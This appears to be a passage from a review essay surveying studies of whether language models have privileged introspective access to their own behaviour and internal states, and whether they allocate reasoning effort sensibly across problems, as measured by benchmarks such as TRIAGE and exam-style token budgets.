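Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and found evidence for privileged access. In one question, a model had to give the second character of what it would write to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to reply at once, without a chain of thought.

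Each model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and an observer trained on the same number of examples about that model. The researchers then tested both on new sets of tasks. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B's short answers | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama-3.1-70B) |
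| Whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama-3.1-70B | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't just come from one model being more capable. More training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although this training contained no self-predictions.

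They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads the property from that simulation. This would explain why the models failed when the property depended on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story, since a model can't work out a whole story before writing its first word.

### Why another study found no privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 open models without any extra training, using pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, with only one sentence in each pair grammatical. The probabilities that a model assigns to the two sentences give a direct measure of its preference:

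direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model questions, such as which of two sentences was better English, and measured its preference between the two possible replies. If a model introspects, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's.

However, a model is always more similar to itself than to anything else, so some advantage would appear even without introspection. Song and colleagues therefore included very similar models, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of the models most similar to it. They also found no privileged access in a second experiment, on predicting the next word.

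They argue that Binder and colleagues' result could reflect differences between Llama and GPT-4o, such as their training data, instead of introspection. I think this is a fair objection, because a near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did. But the stricter test could miss real introspection. If a model predicts its answer by simulating it, a near-copy that does the same will usually arrive at the same answer, so a model could consult its own internal states and still have almost no advantage over a close relative.

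The studies also used questions about different things. "Which sentence is better English?" is about English, so a model can reasonably answer it from what it has learned about grammar without consulting its own probabilities. The question about Mount Fuji is explicitly about the model.

Training also matters. Before special training, Binder and colleagues' models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common response. Neither of the two studies found much introspection in models without such training, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

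Later comparisons have also given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and the observing model did as well as the model predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict what it will do in other cases. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model had seen, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which aren't reasoning models.

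The most relevant comparison for self-monitoring is between a model's predictions of its own success and another model's predictions of it. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a Qwen model and a Llama model each predicted its own and the other's success on questions, without seeing the answers. The two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and at predicting Llama's. When the models could see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

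This counts against privileged access, but *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out a problem with such comparisons. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model can predict another's success from signs of its own. If two models can both name the author of *Middlemarch* and neither can name the builder of some obscure bridge, each can correctly predict the other's results on both questions. The paper therefore also compares models on questions where their results differ, because private knowledge would give a clear advantage only on those.

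### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model much better at predicting its own accuracy without showing what the predictions rely on. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated this by training 10 fairly small open models on five sets of multiple-choice questions: science questions with four or ten options, arithmetic with four or ten options, and medical questions with four. The models had to predict their accuracy before answering, without using a chain of thought. Whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, appeared only in the test.

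Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from a small component added to the network.

Yax and colleagues then compared this confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency was how far the model concentrated its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

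consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, but if the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01.

On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

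The likely reason is that the arithmetic test was much closer to the training questions. The models hadn't trained on easy multiplication, which the test used, but they had trained on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models science and medical questions, confidence followed consistency instead. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency.

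The models also learned to track consistency earlier in training. The researchers call tracking consistency first-person metacognition because it depends on the model's own distribution of answers, which exists for any question. They compare the tracking of accuracy to third-person knowledge, like that of a teacher who has seen a pupil do badly at fractions. Tracking of accuracy worked well on familiar kinds of question but didn't transfer to new subjects.

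When the researchers attached the extra component halfway through the network, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy. This suggests that it had not simply read the consistency from the network's output, where the answer probabilities are almost explicit.

This is good evidence that models can learn to use an internal signal, though not that the signal is private. The main experiments didn't test whether one model could predict another's consistency, and it might do so fairly well by noticing that two options are easy to confuse. Consistency also can't reveal a false belief that the model holds firmly, so this kind of training may do little to catch a model's most confident errors.

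### Error signals during reasoning

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, looked for signs of error at each step of a solution. Three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, solved problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMATH. For each step, the researchers calculated four measures from the model's token probabilities and two from its hidden states, then compared all six with scores from another model trained to assess mathematical reasoning.

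For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy was the best measure. Low entropy tended to go with correct steps. The correlation with the judge's scores was 0.52 on GSM8K but only 0.25 on MATH-500 and 0.27 on MinervaMATH, so the signal was weakest on hard problems, where it would be most useful.

A harder test included steps that the judge was unsure about. Entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.72 across the three models and three sets of problems. Ma and colleagues tried to improve these results by adding some of the confidence in later steps to each earlier step's score. For entropy on GSM8K, this raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.72 but lowered Llama's from 0.67 to 0.61. The adjustment helped in 68.5% of all combinations of measure, model and problem set.

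These results support the claim that an error signal exists, at least on easier problems. They don't show that the models can report it, because the researchers calculated the measures themselves. The labels are also uncertain, since they came from a model instead of human annotators.

### Neurofeedback

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested reporting in language models with a task similar to neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience. In human neurofeedback, a person sees a score based on their brain activity and tries to change it, for example to reduce their fear of spiders.

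Researchers recorded a model's activations, or hidden states, as it processed sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. They then chose a direction in the space of activations and labelled each sentence 1 or 0, depending on whether its activations along that direction fell above or below a threshold. The prompt gave the model up to 256 labelled sentences without explaining the labels, and the model had to label a new one.

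Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and next best on directions along which its activations varied a lot. On every direction, it did much worse than a simple classifier with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

The models could also shift their activations towards a requested label, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers chose the sentence than when the models wrote it.

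Aoki and colleagues object that a reader can work out what the labels mean from the text. If sentences about helping people are labelled 1 and sentences about stealing are labelled 0, any reader can guess the next label. The objection is weaker for directions without an obvious meaning, but an observer might find patterns in the sentences labelled using those directions too. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that the task reveals anything beyond a model's ordinary ability to learn from examples.

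In a stricter test of control, Aoki and colleagues had four Llama and Qwen models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximize a score. The score depended on the model's activations, for example how positive in tone they were, but the prompt did not include this information. An observer reading the conversation couldn't tell what the model was supposed to change.

The researchers compared sessions that rewarded opposite changes. They found a significant difference in the right direction in 45 of 120 tests, but every effect was small, and more than half of the 45 came from the task about positive and negative tone. On that task, the middle layer's activations became more positive even when the scores were random. Failing this test doesn't rule out privileged access, though, because a model might be able to report an internal state that it can't change at will.

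*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' reports on their internal states without changing the text. The researchers used labelled examples to get models to report which belief was dominant internally, then inserted a state representing an opposing belief. This affected the reports, so the reports can't have depended on the wording alone.

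### Detecting an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, used a similar intervention in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when asking it about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations while the model answered.

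To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the word, identify the concept correctly and write coherently. It had to report the thought first because a model that has already written about dust could work out what was going on by reading its own output.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an insertion, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Guessing can't explain this result, and neither can reading the prompt, which was the same with or without an insertion.

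Lindsey also checked whether the insertions made the model more likely to agree in general, and found that they didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model also didn't seem to be claiming a detection just so it could talk about the word, because it still succeeded 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

However, the ability was unreliable. After one insertion, the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean was calm. Stronger insertions could make its replies incoherent. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these rates may be out of date.

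Even a successful report is only partly trustworthy. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt artificial or intrusive, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such details. Inserting a word is also an unnatural intervention, so a model that detects "dust" on a fifth of trials might still be unable to detect errors in its algebra.

### Does the model use the signal?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model uses its internal states. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if the researchers had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier internal state when it judges whether an output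 was its own.

Models' decisions in Christopher Ackerman's Delegate Game suggest that a model can also use a signal without reporting it well. But Liu and colleagues found in their survey of the field that models often did not adapt their behaviour even when their internal states contained information that predicted failure.

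## Does self-knowledge lead to sensible use of effort?

Suppose a model taking an exam knows which questions it can answer and roughly how long each will take. It could do well by skipping the questions it can't answer and starting with the quick ones. This plan takes only simple arithmetic, so you might expect any capable model with good self-knowledge to manage its effort well too. Control of effort would then be a by-product of problem-solving skill and monitoring.

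The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues supports this view, because the models' decisions were mostly reasonable given their estimates of success, and the estimates were the weak point. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, they conclude that dividing effort among problems is a separate ability, which a model can lack even if it reasons well about each problem.

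The two views make different predictions. If control is a by-product, models that solve problems better should usually also budget their effort better. A model should also use any helpful information in its prompt, such as how many points each question is worth.

### Planning before solving

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests how 20 models plan to use a limited number of tokens on a set of about 30 problems. Each model sees all the problems and the token budget, then writes a plan before solving anything. The plan lists the problems to attempt, their order, and how many tokens each one gets. Every problem is worth one point, so the points don't reveal which problems are hard.

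The same model has already tried each problem once in a separate session, and the researchers have recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. In the main test, the budget is half the total number of tokens used in those attempts. The researchers use two rules to score the plan against the recorded attempts, without having it carried out.

Under the advisory rule, the plan's token allocations don't affect the score. Each problem uses up its recorded token count, and scoring stops at the first problem that needs more tokens than remain in the budget. Under the binding rule, each problem uses up its full allocation and earns its point only if that allocation covers the recorded token count.

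The researchers then compare the plan's score with two others. One is the average score from 1,000 random orderings of the problems. The other is the score of an oracle that knows every recorded result and cost and picks the best set of problems that fits the budget:

efficiency = (plan's score − random score) / (oracle's score − random score)

A plan as good as the oracle's has an efficiency of 1, and one no better than a random ordering has an efficiency of 0. Efficiency can also be negative.

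For example, suppose there are three problems and a budget of 7,000 tokens, and the model plans to attempt them in the order A, B, C:

| Problem | Recorded cost | Solved in the record? | Allocation | Advisory rule | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Yes | 1,500 | 1 point | 0 points, allocation too small |
| B | 3,000 | Yes | 3,500 | 1 point | 1 point |
| C | 9,000 | No | 2,000 | Not reached | 0 points |

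The oracle solves A and B and scores 2. The three problems have six possible orders. Two of them put C last and score 2, two put C in the middle and score 1, and two put C first and score 0, because C needs more tokens than the whole budget. The random score is the average, 1. The plan's efficiency is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1 under the advisory rule and (1 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0 under the binding rule. The model chose and ordered the problems perfectly, but under the binding rule it lost half its points by giving A 500 tokens too few.

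Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 10 of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The problems came from four benchmarks covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and expert knowledge. Efficiency averaged 0.10 under the advisory rule and −0.60 under the binding rule. It was higher under the advisory rule in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and benchmark. On average, the plans missed about half of the oracle's points under the advisory rule and 88% under the binding rule.

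Better solvers didn't reliably make better plans. Extended reasoning generally raised accuracy on the problems but had mixed effects on efficiency, and no configuration came first on all four benchmarks. These results are a problem for the simplest form of the by-product view. But better solvers may not have better self-knowledge, in which case the view wouldn't predict better plans.

### Why the binding scores are so low

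The main reason is that the models allocated far too few tokens. In the half-budget plans, 80% of the chosen problems got fewer tokens than their recorded token use, typically about a quarter of it.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta checked this by rescoring 1,143 plans with the same problems, order and total budget but different allocations:

| Allocation | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 |
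| An equal share for each chosen problem, binding | −0.13 |
| The recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 |
| The model's own, advisory | 0.21 |

Using the recorded token counts closed 89% of the gap between the binding and advisory scores. Even an equal split, which uses no information about the problems, closed 57% of it. The models seem to have left much of their token budget unused, since under the binding rule only 2% of problems were planned but not reached before the tokens ran out.

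Other sets contained only problems that the model had solved in the record, so that it couldn't spend tokens on problems it couldn't solve. Ten configurations produced 71 valid plans for these sets, and 66 of the plans had negative efficiency under the binding rule. The median efficiency was −1.69, compared with −0.92 for the same configurations on ordinary sets.

That drop looks worse than it is, because random orderings also score well when every problem is solvable. The gap between random and oracle scores is then small, and any shortfall is large relative to it. If a random ordering scores 15 and the oracle 20, a plan that scores 5 has an efficiency of −2. But the models still gave too few tokens to 79% of the problems they chose. They were better than chance at judging which of two problems needed fewer tokens, putting that problem first 61.5% of the time, against 50% for a random ordering.

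The random orderings always follow the advisory rule, so they never lose a point because of a bad allocation. A negative efficiency such as −0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the models would have done better by planning at random under the binding rule. The equal split is a fairer comparison because it also follows the binding rule, and it still beat the models' own allocations.

The scoring also relies on one recorded attempt per problem. When the researchers repeated the attempts, the model was right all three times or wrong all three times in 83% of cases. The effort it used on a problem typically varied by about 13%, far too little to explain a fourfold shortfall.

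However, a model that knows it has only 1,500 tokens might write a shorter solution. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 the allocations from their own full-budget plans. The models kept within these allocations 37%, 6% and 16% of the time, respectively. Their accuracy rose anyway, and GLM's rose from 10% to 61% on the competition mathematics problems. This jump suggests that the record badly understated what GLM could do on those problems, perhaps because a length limit had cut off some of the original attempts.

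The binding scores therefore mostly show that models are poor at predicting the length of their own solutions, which is a failure of self-knowledge. If a model estimates that problem A will take 1,500 tokens, it's reasonable to allocate 1,500. TRIAGE doesn't measure models' estimates separately from their allocations, so its main result is compatible with either view of control.

### Questions that nobody can answer

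A good plan should also leave out questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed such questions into sets of graduate-level science questions. The 30 configurations left out between 0% and 76% of the unanswerable questions, and six left out fewer than 10%.

On average, the plans assigned 51% of tokens to unanswerable questions. These questions made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a set, an average of 62.5%, so the plans were only a little better than spreading tokens evenly over every question.

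Leaving out unanswerable questions is easy if a model leaves out nearly everything. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination:

discrimination = share of unanswerable questions left out − share of answerable questions left out

Without extended reasoning, Qwen 3.5 35B left out 76% of the unanswerable questions, the most of any configuration. But it also left out many answerable ones, so its discrimination was only 0.20.

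Extended reasoning improved discrimination in all 10 models tested with and without it, raising the average from 0.14 to 0.45. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason made them about 24% less likely to abstain. The results may differ because AbstentionBench presents one question at a time, while a planner can compare a faulty question with sound ones. In any case, noticing that a question lacks information is mostly a judgement about the question, so a model could do it with little knowledge of itself.

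### One exam, one budget

Fan and colleagues measured how models used their tokens while working, rather than asking for a separate plan. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points printed beside each one. The model had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam and could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later. The researchers split its chain of thought at the question numbers to estimate how many tokens it used on each.

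They tested seven models: two small DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the newer DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. These are the average rank correlations:

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
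| Order of solving and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of solving and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The figures for position are adjusted for difficulty, and the first figures for difficulty are adjusted for position. The researchers assigned points at random, so neither position nor difficulty could explain the results in the rows about points.

The models mostly answered questions in order and spent less effort on later ones, especially in long exams. In short exams, they spent more effort on harder questions, but this tendency weakened as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues think the models were reacting to difficulty after starting a question, because a model that planned for difficulty should favor harder questions at least as much when the budget is tight. The number of points a question was worth made almost no difference to the effort spent on it.

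The models never got to many of the questions in the longer exams. Fan and colleagues counted a question as attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it. The five smaller models attempted 80% of the questions in the five-question exams but only 40% in the 20-question exams. In the longest exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted 23% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4 Pro attempted 29%.

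Some decline is unavoidable when four times as many questions share a budget, so it matters more whether the models chose the right questions. To judge this, the researchers had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated the points it could earn per token:

value density = points / tokens used alone, or 0 if the model got the question wrong

A 10-point question that takes 1,000 tokens has a density of 0.01 points per token. A 15-point question that takes 6,000 tokens is worth more, but its density is only 0.0025, so it's a worse choice when tokens are scarce.

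In the 10-question exams with random points, 59% of the questions the models attempted were among those with the highest density, exactly the overlap expected by chance, while 76% were among the earliest questions. The models also spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the larger budget.

### Telling the models to plan

Fan and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the questions differed in difficulty and that the model should plan its use of tokens wisely. With this addition, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions in the 20-question exams, up from 40%. But they still mostly followed the printed order, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The models spread their tokens over more questions but didn't direct them to better ones. Telling them that they could skip questions had a smaller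 effect, and suggesting that they recheck their answers didn't help.

The researchers also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model solved each question separately with the same number of tokens. The shared budget scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average in the five-question exams and 0.4 points lower with 10 questions. With 20 questions it scored 5 points lower, and all seven models did worse with it. Some of that loss may have come from interference between the 20 questions in one conversation, which the equal split removed.

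Question order could also lower scores. When easy questions carried the most points, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 points lower on average if the hard questions came first. They mostly followed the printed order and used up tokens on hard questions that were worth little. Most of the smaller models scored no lower, and Qwen3-32B tended to work through these exams in reverse. The two strongest solvers therefore coped worst with a badly ordered exam, the opposite of what the by-product view predicts.

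The results for points are probably the best evidence that control is a separate ability from monitoring. The prompt gave the points for each question and told the model to maximize its total, but the models still largely ignored the point values. Poor monitoring might explain why a model follows the printed order, since it may not be able to tell which questions are easy. But a model needs no self-knowledge to see that one question is worth 15 points and another is worth 2.

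The prompt may have encouraged the models to work down the list, because it ended by telling them to think through each question carefully. The models also had to track their own token use. Different wording or a running count of the remaining tokens might improve the results. The trained model in Zhao and colleagues' ROI-Reasoning study learned to save more tokens for later problems, so this kind of budgeting is at least partly trainable.

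### Do models spend effort as people do?

Research comparing models with people is more favourable. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) measured how long people took to solve problems and how many tokens reasoning models used on the same ones. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the published study covered seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids took the most.

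*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes results for DeepSeek-R1 in which the average correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens the model wrote was 0.57 within each kind of problem and 0.97 across kinds. At first sight, models that write more on the problems people find harder seem to manage their effort sensibly.

But a model can match the human pattern without deciding how much effort a problem needs. A sum of three numbers takes more steps to write out than a sum of two, and it also takes people longer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, suggest that the models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern.

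To test whether the extra tokens were useful, researchers changed how much gpt-oss-120b wrote before answering. When they removed the chain of thought entirely, accuracy barely changed on five of the six kinds of problem. Most of the reasoning on those five was apparently unnecessary, even though its length was related to how long people took.

Hu and Wang ran a similar test on gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlation with human time was almost the same at every setting. They conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, and that the setting mainly limits how much it can write.

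That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The setting hardly changed the number of tokens the models wrote on arithmetic, and changed it only modestly on most other problems, so the correlation with human time had little room to change. Hu and Wang also tested only two models from one family, and their statistical tests leaned towards no effect but were inconclusive.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence that the models don't simply write a lot out of habit. They compared easier sums with harder ones, such as one-digit with two-digit sums, or sums without carrying with sums that required it. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Vankov and colleagues had found that gpt-oss-120b used similar numbers of tokens for one-digit and two-digit addition, but they looked at only 12 problems. The models seem to respond to fine differences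 in difficulty, but this doesn't show that they can judge whether more work is worthwhile.

### Knowing when to give up

A model may put more work into harder problems overall and still continue too long on the ones it will fail. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) therefore uses the data from de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

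On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the reasoning models' successful attempts were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. The estimates went in the same directions for intuitive reasoning problems. On a task about relationships between items, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but the models made only five to eight mistakes each.

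Some people seem to have given up early on the grid puzzles. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Failed chains of thought from the models contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of the same length.

These results are consistent with models being poor at giving up, but they don't prove that the extra thinking was a mistake. A long attempt may have had a good chance of success even though it failed. Wang proposes testing this by randomly giving a model different budgets for the same problem and measuring how its chance of success changes. The six models, all open and including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, tried each puzzle only once. The comparison is therefore between different models' attempts and can't show when a particular model stops.

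Other research looks at overthinking, or using more reasoning on a problem than it needs. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result. It was less accurate on the two-step task, so it used the extra tokens on the problem that needed them less.

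Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy. A share that large suggests real waste, although a model can't always predict which steps will matter, and a check that finds no error may still have been worth making.

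### When a simple task still needs thinking

A longer answer is sometimes the better use of effort, even on an easy task. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave seven fairly small models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The models answered either immediately or after a chain of thought.

When the models answered at once, they did little or no better than guessing in most conditions, and their answers depended too much on the last few letters. With a chain of thought, they recounted the sequence and gave nearly equal weight to every letter. A model that skipped the reasoning because people find counting easy would have saved tokens but often got the answer wrong.

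The researchers varied the length of the sequence and the margin between the counts of the two letters. With 40 target letters, for example, a split of 24 to 16 is easier to judge than one of 21 to 19. The chain of thought got longer much more as the number of letters increased than as the two counts moved closer together.

This is mostly what an exact count requires, though it looks like poor adjustment to difficulty. Counting 40 letters takes about the same number of steps whether or not the count is close, although a careful counter could stop once one letter had an unbeatable lead. The finding also shows that the number of tokens can follow the amount of work a problem takes without the model separately judging how much effort to spend. Xue and colleagues didn't test people on the task, so the study doesn't directly compare the models' effort with human effort.

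In another experiment, the models played 10 games in a row without a chain of thought, with feedback after each one on whether they had been right. As the games went on, they put less probability on the correct answers, yet their choices became more decisive. Feedback about their failures evidently didn't make them more cautious. The models couldn't switch to a chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned to ask for one.

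### Stronger models

These tests all used small models, open models or models that were not their developers' strongest. TRIAGE included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the newest models in the exam study were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models, which may allocate their effort better.

Dahal and colleagues' work on agents gives some indirect evidence about stronger models. GPT-5.5 left most of its calls unused when it managed its own work on the program-rebuilding tasks, and it scored higher when the scaffolding kept it working. Stopping too early is a different mistake from the long failed attempts in Wang's study.
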